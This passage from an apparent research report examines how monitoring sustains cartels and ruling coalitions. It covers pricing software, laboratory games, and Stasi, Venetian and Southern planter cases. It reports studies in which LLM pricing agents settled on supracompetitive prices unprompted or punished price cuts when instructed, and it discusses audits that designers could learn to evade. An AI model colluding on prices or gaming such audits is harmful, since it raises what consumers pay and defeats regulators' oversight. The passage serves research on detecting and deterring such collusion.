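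Speed can't be the whole explanation either. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing programs, and fast matching should have raised them sooner. Assad and colleagues suspect that the programs gradually learned that undercutting was unprofitable, as pricing algorithms have done in computer simulations. Another possibility is that competing stations bought the same program, so that one supplier was in effect setting both prices. Clark and Ershov note that outsiders can't observe which program a station uses, and recommend that competition authorities conduct a census.

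The German and Australian results are also hard to reconcile. Prices rose in Melbourne when one retailer became slower than the rest, but not in German postcodes with one fast station and one slow one. Neither study can settle why. Perhaps the other Melbourne retailers all knew that Coles had lost its data, while a German manager might not have known that the station across the road had bought software. Or the German study may have misclassified enough stations to hide a small effect.

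### Services that pool private figures

German pricing software used public prices. Other services collect figures that competitors would normally keep private, then send back advice or comparisons. Competition lawyers call an arrangement *hub-and-spoke* when firms coordinate through an intermediary without dealing with each other directly.

RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to apartment landlords. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits against it in 2022 and 2023, in which plaintiffs claimed that the software allowed landlords to coordinate on higher rents. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it private details of their leases, that the software used these details to recommend rents to all of them, and that RealPage pressed landlords to accept the recommendations and made overriding them inconvenient.

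The Justice Department had made a related complaint in 2023 against Agri Stats, which collects detailed figures from meat processors and sends them reports comparing their performance with their competitors'. The department alleged that processors used the reports to raise prices and limit output, and that Agri Stats withheld the reports from the companies that bought the meat. If so, buyers and journalists could not use the figures to find a cheaper seller, and their ability to do that was the one thing that made disclosure work in Israel.

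A service like RealPage could help a cartel more than a public website can. It records both the rent it recommended and the rent the landlord charged, so it can measure every departure from its recommendations without asking anyone. The lysine producers had to rely on telephone calls to each other to check compliance. But a landlord who ignores the advice loses nothing unless the service or the other landlords respond, and pressure from a software supplier is much milder than a price war.

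Higher rents among the software's users wouldn't prove coordination. A landlord may learn from the software that the rent was too low and raise it, even if no competitor uses the same program. The German comparison helps separate these explanations, because a station with no competitors could have gained from better forecasts but not from softer competition, and it gained nothing measurable.

### How long the higher prices lasted

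In some of these markets, prices stayed up throughout the period measured. Danish concrete prices remained near their new level until the data ended in late 1995. In Melbourne, the new pattern continued through 2018, until two of the large retailers' petrol businesses changed owners or formed new alliances in early 2019.

These results don't measure how long a coalition survived, because without a known agreement there is no date on which one began or ended. Prices might also stay high because each firm separately finds a high price profitable, as with the two stations on a road.

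Inferring stability from prices is also difficult. Sellers who can see each other's prices more easily may keep their old price, which leaves them a wider margin for bad times, or they may raise it. A higher price makes undercutting more tempting, so a group that raises its price far enough will be as fragile as it was before. Concrete producers in Aarhus and petrol stations in Chile evidently took at least part of the benefit as higher prices, but nobody knows how much more stable they became, if at all.

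Sellers may also need a long time to learn how to use information about their rivals' prices. Petrol stations in Perth, Australia, have to tell the government each day what they will charge the next day. According to research that Luco cites, they took twelve years to work out how to use this system to coordinate their prices. A study of the system's first two or three years would probably have concluded that it did no harm.

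## Controlled experiments with people and with AI agents

In a laboratory, economists can control what each seller knows about its rivals, which nobody studying those markets could do. They pay volunteers to play a repeated game, and they vary the information the players receive.

The usual game is a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, and they face the same temptation to defect as members of a cartel. After each round, a computer ends the game with a fixed probability, so players never know which round will be the last. A 10 per cent chance of ending corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9.

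### What clearer signals did for people

In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) had 240 Ohio State University students play this game. After each round, both players in a pair saw the same number, which tended to be higher if they had cooperated but also varied at random. The amount of random variation differed between groups, and one group had none. Two other groups served as benchmarks. One saw no number, and the other saw everything but changed partners every round, so nobody could punish anyone.

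The table gives average earnings on a scale where 0 per cent means that both players always defect and 100 per cent means that both always cooperate. The middle column shows the highest average earnings that self-interested players could sustain if both followed the same strategy.

| Shared signal | Theoretical maximum | What students achieved |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 84.5% |
| Low noise | 94.8% | 77.4% |
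| Medium noise | 48.6% | 69.5% |
| High noise | 0% | 46.7% |
| No signal | 0% | 27.0% |
| New partner every round | 0% | 41.8% |

Clearer signals helped, which some earlier experiments had not found. But going from high noise to none raised the students' earnings by only 38 percentage points, while the theoretical maximum rose by 100. Students didn't take full advantage of good information. They also kept cooperating when the information was bad and they had no selfish reason to cooperate. Aoyagi and Fréchette attribute this high level of cooperation to their payoffs, which they had chosen to make cooperation attractive.

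All six groups earned about the same in the first game, and the differences appeared only with practice. Cooperation then rose in the groups where it was possible in theory and fell in the others, and by the third game the groups had almost reached their final levels. The table omits the early games.

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested three versions of a repeated game with 206 people at New York University. Under perfect monitoring, players saw each other's choices. In the other two versions, they saw signals of those choices that were wrong 10 per cent of the time. Under public monitoring both players saw both signals, while under private monitoring each saw only the signal about the other, and so couldn't tell whether the other had reason to suspect them.

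In the last four games, players cooperated 46 per cent of the time under perfect monitoring, 58 per cent under public monitoring and 46 per cent under private monitoring. Aoyagi and colleagues found the private monitoring result remarkable because, in theory, cooperation there requires players to randomise their choices in a finely balanced way. The public monitoring result is also odd, because a few errors visible to everyone seem to have increased cooperation. Other experiments have given conflicting results on whether small errors help or hurt cooperation.

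Part of the explanation is that players often forgave signs of defection. After cooperating and then seeing such a sign, they cooperated again 41 per cent of the time under perfect monitoring, 55 per cent under public monitoring and 47 per cent under private monitoring. In the published version, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) conclude that such changes in strategy reduce the harm from noise. A coalition whose members already forgive occasional bad signs would gain little from an AI that removed the last few errors in its information. It would gain more if its information had been as poor as that of the high-noise group in Ohio.

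### Two minutes of conversation

Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, tested Sannikov and Skrzypacz's theory about quick reactions in an experiment with 288 people at Tilburg University. Pairs of players acted as firms that saw only a noisy market price. Some could change their output every round, others every second or third round. Bigoni and colleagues set the parameters so that, in theory, collusion could last only when players could change output every second round. Half the players could exchange text messages for two minutes before each game.

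| Firms could change output | Cooperation without chat | Cooperation with chat | First spell of cooperation, with chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 27.7% | 70.1% | 2.9 rounds |
| Every second round | 24.1% | 73.9% | 5.9 rounds |
| Every third round | 22.9% | 66.0% | 3.1 rounds |

Speed made no clear difference without the chat. When participants could chat, cooperation rose to two and a half to three times its previous level, even at the speeds where theory rules out collusion. The first spell of cooperation lasted longest at the middle speed, as the theory predicts, but this was partly because games at that speed happened to run longer.

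The messages show that many players understood the danger of false alarms. One wrote, "If you get a loss its the shock not me". Hasty punishment does the most harm when players can react every round, and in that setting they talked about being lenient in 18.5 per cent of chats, compared with 4.8 per cent when they could react only every third round.

Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2020), in *Communication and Market Sharing*, compared talk with monitoring directly. In Hamburg, 300 students played in groups of three firms, each with a home market that the others could invade. Some groups saw how much each rival had sold in each market, and the rest saw only the rivals' combined sales. Some groups also had a single three-minute chat after the tenth of 20 rounds. The competitive price was 20 and the monopoly price 38. Average prices in the last ten rounds were:

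| | Rivals' combined sales | Each rival's sales |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | 21.8 | 23.7 |
| One chat | 33.8 | 34.1 |

One conversation raised prices by more than 10, while seeing each rival's sales raised them by at most 2. The smaller effect could be due to chance, although figures for individual firms did have a statistically significant effect in a version with four markets and no chat. Chat raised prices mainly when every member of the group explicitly agreed to a plan. These agreements were not binding, but most groups kept to them until the last two rounds. In several older experiments that Freitag and colleagues review, figures for individual firms made markets more competitive because firms copied the rival earning the most, usually the one producing the most.

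These results fit the records of past cartels, in which failed bargaining ended more episodes than cheating did. But the experiment understates what monitoring contributes, because the groups without individual figures could still see that some firm had invaded a market, but not which one. It also makes agreement look easier than it usually is, because the three firms were identical and an equal split was the obvious deal, which it never was for ADM and Ajinomoto.

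### Programs that learned by trial and error

Experiments on pricing software began with *Q-learning*, in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each action earns in each situation. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let such programs set prices against each other. As Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished a rival that cut its price and then returned to the high price. Calvano's group found similar behaviour in 2021 when the programs had imperfect information about each other.

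Other researchers have since disputed how much of this is collusion. A program may charge a high price only because it stopped experimenting too early. Programs that also learn from what other prices would have earned may end up competing.

High prices alone can't settle the dispute, so Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared its rival's response with what the rival did in the original. When the sellers were Q-learning programs, the rival punished the cut by lowering its own price in the next round by 1.3 cents for every cent of the cut, and the seller that had cut its price first lost money.

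In a simulated financial market, Q-learning traders limited their trading almost as much as a cartel would, but none of them punished cheating, and cheating was profitable. They had given up aggressive trading because random noise had made it look unprofitable. When Tran and Yu reduced the noise, the traders responded to cheating, but too weakly to deter it. Poor information can therefore lead traders to act like a cartel even when nothing deters cheating.

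### Language models that nobody told to collude

Q-learning programs may need millions of rounds of practice, but large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can set prices straight away. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) paired agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and told each one to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or saying that the rival was a program. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level.

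The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Agents whose instructions repeated the goal of long-run profit earned nearly as much as a monopolist. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price could increase the number of units sold, agents charged less, though still more than the competitive price. Fish and colleagues also reset some markets and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, after which prices rose. In a 2026 version of the paper, they report that the main results hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

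Lee put four sellers in each market and used the cheapest model from each of four companies, with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each, for 200 rounds. When all four sellers used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79 per cent of the extra profit a monopolist would make compared with competing firms. The figure was 72 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24 per cent for a DeepSeek model. Sellers using OpenAI's GPT-5 nano captured none of it, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled.

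Mixing models didn't reliably prevent high prices, but two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep any market from settling. Gemini led prices up and then earned the least of the three models that had colluded, because the others charged a few cents less. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. The sellers in Lee's experiment could see every rival's price, so a failure to detect undercutting can't explain Gemini's low response rate.

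Tran and Yu found the same gap between detecting a price cut and punishing it. The table shows how much a seller in their tests lowered its price in response to a rival's cut. A seller that cared only about the current round's profit would respond to a one-cent cut by lowering its own price by 0.3 to 0.4 cents, so only a larger response counts as punishment.

| Seller | Response to a one-cent cut | Did the cut pay? |
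|---|---|---|
| Q-learning program | 1.3 cents | No |
| Qwen3-8B, no instruction to collude | 0.1 cents | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B, instructed to collude and punish | 1.7 cents | No |
| GPT-5.2, no instruction to collude | 1.0 cents | Unclear |

Of the nine pricing agents, GPT-5.2 was the only uninstructed language model that punished, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Many of the others set prices that depended on arbitrary features of the setting, such as whether costs appeared in units ten times as large. Fish and colleagues had inferred punishment partly because an agent's price followed its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found the same statistical pattern in an agent that optimized only for the current round and so had no reason to punish.

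The agents' writing did not reliably predict their actions. Several open-weight models (models that anyone can download) wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated. In the financial market, Qwen3-8B traders that could send one message a round usually proposed acting together, but none made a threat or responded to a deviation. Conversation had helped the students in Tilburg and Hamburg coordinate far more than it helped these agents.

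### Agents that learned or received orders to punish

Tran and Yu also trained small language models by rewarding them for profit. A model that practised against a copy of itself learned to charge a fixed markup, whatever its rival charged. A model that practised against a rival that always copied its last price learned to keep prices high, but not to punish price cuts, because that rival never cut its price first. A model that practised against a rival that habitually cut prices learned to match the cuts.

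When paired, two copies of the model trained against the copying rival earned 1.5 times the competitive profit, and so did two copies of the model trained against the cheat, in the first training run. An observer who looked only at prices and profits couldn't have told the pairs apart, but cheating was profitable in one and not in the other. The arrangement that deterred cheating appeared in only four of nine training runs, and even then price cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable.

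No language model learned on its own to deter the cheat with a price war, although doing so would have been profitable in the long run. A price war costs money at first, and the models tried one no more than 23 times in about 40,000 responses, too rarely to learn that it worked. When Tran and Yu forced a price war into one response in ten, the models learned to use it, but mostly only in situations like those they had practised in.

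A coalition that wants its agents to punish can instruct them to do so, and Qwen3-8B punished when instructed, as the table shows. Uninstructed agents tend not to punish, which is somewhat reassuring about firms that drift into high prices by accident but offers very little reassurance about firms that intend to collude.

AI agents instructed to punish cheating still need good information to do it. When Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B traders to punish aggressive trading, the traders responded to a forced deviation. But when they could see only the market's total orders, their response was too small to distinguish from none, and cheating was profitable. Tran and Yu classify this as a case of false alarms. It is the AI experiment closest to Green and Porter's problem.

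### Measures against collusion among agents

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) sort the methods that human institutions use against collusion into five groups: sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. They propose versions of these for AI agents. An agent caught colluding could lose reward, tools, communication channels or access to the market. The first agent to abandon a suspected scheme and hand over its records could escape penalties, and those that came later could receive smaller reductions. A platform could also introduce dedicated whistleblower agents.

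Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Chica and co-authors in which Q-learning programs set prices for competing platforms. A penalty for charging more than the market average cut collusion sharply, and a large enough penalty almost eliminated it. This kind of penalty doesn't require proof of collusion, but someone must write it into the programs' learning rule, which authorities usually can't do when the programs belong to private firms.

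Telling AI agents not to collude seems to achieve little. Lee summarises a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors with pairs of agents built on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which firms could divide two products between them. The experiment had 90 runs under each set of rules. A ban written into the agents' instructions didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

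Tran and Yu's forced price cut could serve as an audit. An authority with a copy of a firm's pricing agent could check whether the agent punishes rivals, rather than wait for a real price war. The authority would also need a realistic copy of the market, and Tran and Yu acknowledge that designers can learn from the published test what an auditor would look for.

Sanctions also depend on knowing who the offender is. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can slightly alter a penalised agent and release it as a new one with a clean record. A cartel of AI agents would have the same problem punishing defectors, unless it punished the firms behind them.

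### From small games to real coalitions

Players in these experiments could usually punish a partner only by competing or defecting, which cost a few dollars at most. The experiments may therefore understate how much a coalition that can imprison or kill defectors would gain from better monitoring. They may overstate the gain for a cartel that new producers can undercut, because no outside firm could enter these games.

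Players in the laboratory could also count on the rules and payoffs staying the same, however the last round went. In a ruling clique, the payoffs change. A minister who helps the ruler remove a rival faces a stronger ruler afterwards, and may have less reason to cooperate and less chance of resisting.

None of these experiments let one member observe the others without being observed in return, so none provides direct evidence about one-sided monitoring. In the AI experiments, the agents acted as the firms. None had an AI auditor checking the accounts of human members, which is the arrangement Forethought describes and the one most relevant to whether cheap monitoring would have kept the lysine producers together.

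## How oligarchies and dictatorships police their own members

Cheating ended few of the cartels on record, but a dictator's allies are the people most likely to end his rule. The political scientist Milan Svolik collected data on the dictators who held office between 1946 and 2008, about two-thirds of whom lost power by unconstitutional means. Of the 303 such exits he could classify, insiders caused 205 (68 per cent) and popular uprisings caused 32. Insiders therefore overthrew nearly half of all the dictators in the data.

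These figures don't show how often defection destroyed a ruling group, though, because a group can survive the fall of its leader. Allies who remove a ruler may be breaking the group's bargain or enforcing it. When Soviet leaders forced out Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, they complained, among other things, that he made decisions without them, and their party stayed in power until 1991. The figures also leave out failed plots and plots that nobody dared to start.

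### When one member can swallow the rest

Unlike in the models of cartels, one successful betrayal in a ruling group can change who is able to punish whom. Suppose a ruler commands four army divisions and each of his five allies commands one. Together, the allies can defeat him with five divisions to his four. If he arrests one ally and takes over that division, he has five and they have four.

The eight firms in the earlier example could hold their cartel together even if they took a year to discover cheating. These five allies need a warning before the arrest, because finding out even a day afterwards would be too late, and they have to trust each other enough to act on it. They also can't take the ruler to court, whereas members of Austria's registered cartels could sue each other.

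Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models a dictator who tries to gain power at his allies' expense, while they try to deter him by threatening a coup. The dictatorship is "contested" as long as they could plausibly carry out the threat. It becomes "established" once the dictator is so powerful that a coup would be hopeless, and the allies then keep their posts only while he wants them to.

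Ahmad Hassan al-Bakr took power in Iraq in a coup in July 1968. Within two weeks he had expelled two officers who had helped him. Over the next few years he removed other military plotters, including Salih Mahdi Ammash, whom he sent abroad as an ambassador. He never had to face all of them together. Meanwhile, his deputy, Saddam Hussein, built up the ruling party's security apparatus. In 1979 Hussein pushed al-Bakr aside and had senior party members shot.

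But dismissals are easy to misread. Baturo and Olar point out that elite politics in autocracies is often mundane and non-violent, and that it isn't always clear whether a new post is a reward or a punishment. The other allies have the same difficulty as outside researchers. A colleague's posting to a distant embassy may be the start of a purge or an ordinary reshuffle, and if they wait to find out, they may lose their chance to resist.

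### Promises that supporters can check

A ruler's power to betray his allies can also hurt him, because people who expect betrayal won't help him win power. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models this problem.

In the model, leaders fight for control of an island that yields a steady income. To win, a leader needs captains, who fight in return for a promised share of the income. Once he has won, he won't need them until the next challenger arrives, so he is tempted to keep their share for himself.

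In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields 90 a year and a challenger arrives every five years on average. Fighting a battle costs each captain 5, and everyone discounts future income at 5 per cent a year. If the ruler and his challengers always have 30 captains each, every battle is an even contest, and a captain will fight only for an income of at least 2.5 a year. Paying all 30 captains costs 75 and leaves the ruler 15. Allowing for the battles he may lose, keeping his word is worth

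(90 − 75) / (0.05 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 100.

The 0.2 is the yearly rate of challenges, and he survives half of them. If he pays nobody, he keeps the whole 90 until the next challenger arrives and defeats him. That is worth

90 / (0.05 + 0.2) = 360.

Whether he can be trusted depends on what happens after he cheats one captain. Myerson compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What follows if the ruler cheats one captain | What the leader can recruit |
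|---|---|---|
| Absolute ruler | Only that captain withdraws support, because the others don't find out | Nobody, if rivals have more than about 12 captains |
| Weak court | All the captains find out and stay away from the next battle | Nobody, if rivals have more than about 16 |
| Strong court | All the captains find out and bring him down at once | 30 captains, against rivals with 30 |

A court here is any regular gathering of the leader's main supporters. It can work with very little information, because courtiers may realize that something is wrong when even one of them is absent without explanation. But in this example, information isn't enough. With a weak court, all the captains know that the ruler has cheated, and he still prefers 360 to 100. He keeps his promises only if they can also depose him before he enjoys the money.

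A leader competing for power does better if his supporters can watch and remove him. Myerson thinks even a secret organisation such as al-Qaeda may need a safe place where its activists can meet together with their leaders.

Once in power, the leader would like to be rid of the court. Stalin and Ivan the Terrible terrorised their own courtiers, and Myerson treats such cases as exceptions in which the early supporters misjudged what would happen to them. New technology could make this mistake more common. A general who helped a leader to power when nobody could read all the army's messages made a reasonable bargain, but software bought ten years later might undo it. The model also assumes that a ruler will always need willing captains in a crisis, and very capable AI might remove that need.

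Myerson also considers an oligarchy whose members share the income equally. Since each new member takes a full share, the existing members prefer to keep the group small. In the example, oligarchies competing with one another have 18 members each. Against a monarch with 30 captains, the oligarchs would choose to have 22 members and would win about 39 per cent of battles, so oligarchies may be weak even when nobody in them cheats.

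### What a council lets the allies see

In Boix and Svolik's model, a ruler already in office can secretly take more than his agreed share. His allies can punish him only by rebelling, which works only if enough of them join. Each ally therefore has to guess whether the ruler has cheated and whether the others think so too.

The allies may punish a ruler who has kept his word, just as a cartel may mistake weak demand for cheating. If bad harvests cut the allies' income one year in five, and they rebel whenever it falls, the arrangement will last only five years on average, even with an honest ruler. A council that meets regularly to review the accounts lets the allies distinguish a bad harvest from theft. It also lets each of them see that the others know which it was.

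A seat on a council may not be enough to restrain the ruler. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain a leader only if they give other elites access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers and reduces the leader's control over money and appointments. An ally who runs the defence ministry can act on what he learns in council, but one who has only a council seat may just get earlier warning that he is about to lose it.

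But giving allies ministries and armies also makes it easier for them to overthrow a ruler who has kept his promises. Paine calls this the threat-enhancing effect, and finds that once a model includes it, sharing power does not always solve the problem of broken promises. Better information can add to the danger, because if an auditor showed the allies exactly how many loyal troops the ruler had, they would know when to attempt a coup.

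Even so, the effect of monitoring in these models depends fairly clearly on who receives the information. If AI showed every ally the state's accounts, appointments and troop movements, it would do a council's work more thoroughly and help a group of roughly equal partners stay together. If it reported only to the ruler, he would learn which allies were unhappy, whether they had spoken to one another, and which of them the others would not defend. He could then remove them one at a time, as al-Bakr did, and turn the oligarchy into personal rule.

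An established ruler has little reason to accept mutual monitoring, which lets his allies watch him too, and strong reason to buy a system that lets only him watch them. His allies have the best chance of insisting on mutual monitoring before he takes power, or when he badly needs their help.

### Loyal aides or able ones

Rulers who can't tell which aides are loyal often appoint mediocre ones to protect themselves. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed this choice in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), which Gehlbach describes as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. A vizier, the ruler's chief minister, may receive an offer from someone plotting to overthrow the ruler. A competent vizier is better at judging whether the plot will succeed, and so is more likely to join the plots that will.

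Suppose three plots in ten would succeed, and a vizier would gain 10 by joining a successful plot but be killed for joining a failed one, which we count as a loss of 30. A vizier who can't tell which plots will succeed would lose 18 on average by joining one (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 30), and so stays loyal. The ruler is less safe with a vizier who can tell, because that vizier would join the three that will succeed.

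If monitoring software exposed at least a quarter of the plots that would otherwise have succeeded, even the able vizier would no longer gain by joining them. The ruler could then appoint competent people, and the regime might govern better and last longer. This assumes that the able vizier doesn't also run the monitoring system, which would help him judge a plot's chances. Gehlbach is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a newer model in which the ruler's right-hand man can try to take the ruler's place.

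Monitoring subordinates for disloyalty also doesn't get a ruler good advice. Egorov and Sonin (2024) describe dictators who end up in an "informational vacuum", surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates. They argue that the ministries, committees and intelligence services that should inform the ruler are often set up to do the opposite.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) argues that repression can make this worse. Repression makes a dictator less likely to fall, but it also makes falling more dangerous for him, because more enemies would want revenge. He then cares even more about loyalty and less about competence, and makes worse decisions. An AI monitor that flagged every critical message from a minister could also worsen his decisions, since ministers would stop writing such messages. One-sided monitoring might therefore protect a ruler from coups but make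 him more likely to start a disastrous war.

### Which kind of rule lasts longer

No cross-national data record who could monitor whom inside a regime. The closest substitute is a classification of dictatorships by whether a party, the military or a single person holds power. Barbara Geddes's 1999 study found that military regimes lasted about nine years on average, personal dictatorships about 15, and single-party regimes about 23. According to *Accessing the State*, later research has broadly agreed that regimes with an established ruling party tend to outlast military and personal dictatorships.

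Party regimes come closest to mutual monitoring, because their leaders usually have to face a central committee or politburo. On this reading, shared rule with institutions lasts longer than personal rule. But officers in a junta can also watch and threaten one another, and juntas last the shortest time of all. Geddes argues that this is because officers often care more about keeping the army united than about governing, and can return to barracks with their careers intact. Giving up power is therefore a workable option for them, as leaving a cartel is for a firm.

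Ruling parties may also last for reasons that have little to do with monitoring. Some came to power through long revolutionary wars, which may have made their members unusually loyal to one another. The classification of regimes is also partly circular, because a party regime whose leader gathers all power may be classed as personal, leaving the party category with those where power sharing survived.

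The answer also depends on whether the aim is to keep the leader or the group in power. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* notes that communist parties typically stay in power for a long time but change leaders more often. Mexico's ruling party held the presidency for 71 years, until 2000, and from 1934 each of its presidents left after a single six-year term. Regular succession gave ambitious members a reason to wait their turn instead of plotting, and limited how much power any president could gather.

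Stalin's rule is the opposite case, in which monitoring was one-sided. By Khrushchev's later account, 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934 were arrested and shot, mostly in 1937 and 1938. Stalin ruled until his death in 1953, and the party outlived him by decades. The coalition therefore survived if it means the party, but not if it means the people who shared power in 1934, most of whom were dead within five years.

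There is only limited evidence that personal dictatorships collapse when the dictator dies. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. The remaining insiders all stand to lose if they fight over the succession, so they often agree on someone quickly. However, the figure covers party leaders and monarchs as well as personal rulers, and dictators who die in office probably had unusually secure regimes to begin with.

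The best-supported conclusion is that one-sided monitoring lengthens the rule of the person who has it. It is clearly bad for the ruler's individual allies, and its effect on how long the regime lasts is uncertain. People living under the regime may care little which insiders survive, except that personal rule removes some of those who could have stopped the ruler's worst decisions.

### Venice's Council of Ten

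The Venetian nobility is probably the best historical example of a ruling group that watched its own leader. In 1297 Venice largely restricted membership of its Great Council to families already in it, and these families shared out public offices until Napoleon's army ended the republic 500 years later.

After a group of nobles attempted a coup in Venice in 1310, the Great Council set up the Council of Ten to guard against conspiracies. It was meant to be temporary but became permanent in 1335. The Great Council elected the Ten for one year and barred them from serving consecutive terms, and no two could come from the same family. They sat with the doge, Venice's head of state, and his six councillors. Three of the Ten served as heads, rotating monthly. The Ten had informers and secret funds and could order executions, but no elected member held these powers for long.

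Venice's Council of Ten acted even against the doge. In 1355 Doge Marino Faliero plotted to overthrow the nobles and make himself lord of Venice. Some of the conspirators talked, and the Ten had him beheaded within days. In 1457 they forced Francesco Foscari to resign after 34 years as doge. A doge was not allowed to be alone when he opened letters from foreign governments, and from 1501 officials examined each doge's conduct after his death and could fine his heirs. These checks made Venice an unusually complete example of Myerson's strong court.

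The Ten also made mistakes. In 1622 they executed the nobleman Antonio Foscarini for passing secrets to foreign powers, but the evidence was false, and in January 1623 they publicly declared him innocent. The nobles also worried that the Ten themselves would take over. In 1582 the Great Council refused to elect the extra members who had helped the Ten extend their authority into finance and foreign affairs.

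Venice's long life alone can't show that mutual monitoring was the reason it lasted. Venice was also rich and hard to invade, and it chose its doge by a complicated mixture of elections and lotteries that made it difficult for one faction to win. But its history fits the models in that its monitors answered to the whole group and could act against the leader at once. Venice also had the trouble Myerson predicts for oligarchies. In 1646, during an expensive war with the Ottoman Empire, the nobles began admitting new families for 100,000 ducats each, after centuries of keeping almost everyone out.

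### The planters who fined each other

White landowners in the American South, who controlled the state governments, instead used the courts to punish members of their own group. After the Civil War ended slavery, planters had to compete for Black workers. One Louisiana planter complained that by outbidding each other they had put themselves at the "mercy and power of their agricultural servants". The planters would all gain from keeping wages low, but each could gain more by hiring away a neighbour's workers.

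Every Southern state except Tennessee made it a crime, known as *enticement*, to hire someone already under contract to another employer, and fined employers who did so (Naidu 2010, *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets*). Many farm workers were sharecroppers, who worked a planter's land for part of the crop, usually under contract for the season.

Breaches were fairly easy to detect, since a planter who lost a worker could often find out where the worker had gone, but planters had lacked a reliable way to punish them. In an 1885 case, Alabama courts ruled that an employer was guilty even without knowing about the worker's earlier contract. In a 1923 case, Arkansas courts convicted a company even though it had paid two planters for the right to hire their sharecropper. The threat of punishment was often enough to deter employers. A South Carolina congressman testified in the early 1890s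 that when an employer merely said he had a contract with a worker, "no other farmer dares employ the man".

Naidu compares places and years with different fines between 1875 and 1930. Raising the fine by 13 dollars, or about 10 per cent, reduced the chance that a Black sharecropper would move by 12 per cent. It also lowered daily farm wages by about one cent and reduced the extra pay that Black workers gained with each year of experience. These laws are a better test than many others of the period because they applied mainly to white landowners who could afford to pay, while courts enforced laws against Black workers much more selectively.

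The evidence on moves is narrower than the evidence on wages because it comes from 172 Black tenants in one Arkansas county. The fine changed only twice there, so other events in those years could have affected the result. The study also measures the laws' effects on workers, and doesn't show how long the planters would have kept cooperating without the laws.

The planters' case is still useful for thinking about AI because their coalition gained mainly from better punishment. Software that identified which neighbour had hired a missing worker would have added little where everyone already knew, though it might have helped more with employers farther away. Trudeau's *Licensing Emigrant Agents and African American Migration* describes how railroads in the West and coal mines in Kentucky and West Virginia sent recruiters, known as emigrant agents, into the South. Southern states made these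 agents buy expensive licences, but they could not fine a factory in Chicago for offering better pay. During the First World War, northern employers began hiring Black Southerners in large numbers, and hundreds of thousands left the South.

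## What surveillance has done for authoritarian rulers

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, watched the population about as closely as any government did before computers, and the state collapsed anyway. In the 1980s the Stasi listed around 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 informers, roughly one employee for every 200 people and one informer for every 120. *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*, a page from Germany's federal archives, gives a higher count of about 189,000 informers by 1989, one for every 90 citizens.

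East Germany's ruling party held power for forty years, with no mass uprising between 1953 and 1989. The Stasi was not the only reason. About 2.7 million people left the country before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and the Soviet Union kept a large army there throughout.

By the autumn of 1989 the Soviet leadership was no longer willing to use its army against protesters. In October East Germany's Politburo, the ruling party's top committee, removed the country's leader, Erich Honecker. Erich Mielke, who had run the Stasi and its surveillance since 1957, voted for the removal. The Wall opened in November, and within a year East Germany no longer existed. Its government had known a great deal about its opponents but had lost the will to use force against them.

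### What the informers left behind

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) examines how Stasi surveillance affected people by comparing neighbouring East German counties on opposite sides of district borders. Simply comparing heavily watched counties with lightly watched ones could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already hostile or poor. Berlin decided almost everything centrally, but each Stasi district office chose how to watch its own territory, so neighbouring counties under the same national policies could have quite different numbers of informers. To remove the influence of local conditions, the study also predicted each county's share of informers from the shares in the rest of its district.

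On average, 0.38 per cent of an East German county's residents were active informers. Where the share was about 0.14 percentage points higher, people's trust in strangers after German reunification was a tenth of a standard deviation lower. Residents there also earned 84 euros a month less and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. Lichter and colleagues kept the main finding about trust in the version they published in 2021. The method relies on the assumption that nothing else important changed at the district borders, which is plausible but hard to prove.

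A ruler may not mind if citizens distrust one another, since distrustful people find it harder to organise. Using software to read messages doesn't require recruiting anyone's friends as informers, so it might damage trust less. But it would miss conversations at home that informers could hear.

### Protest and shirking in Poland

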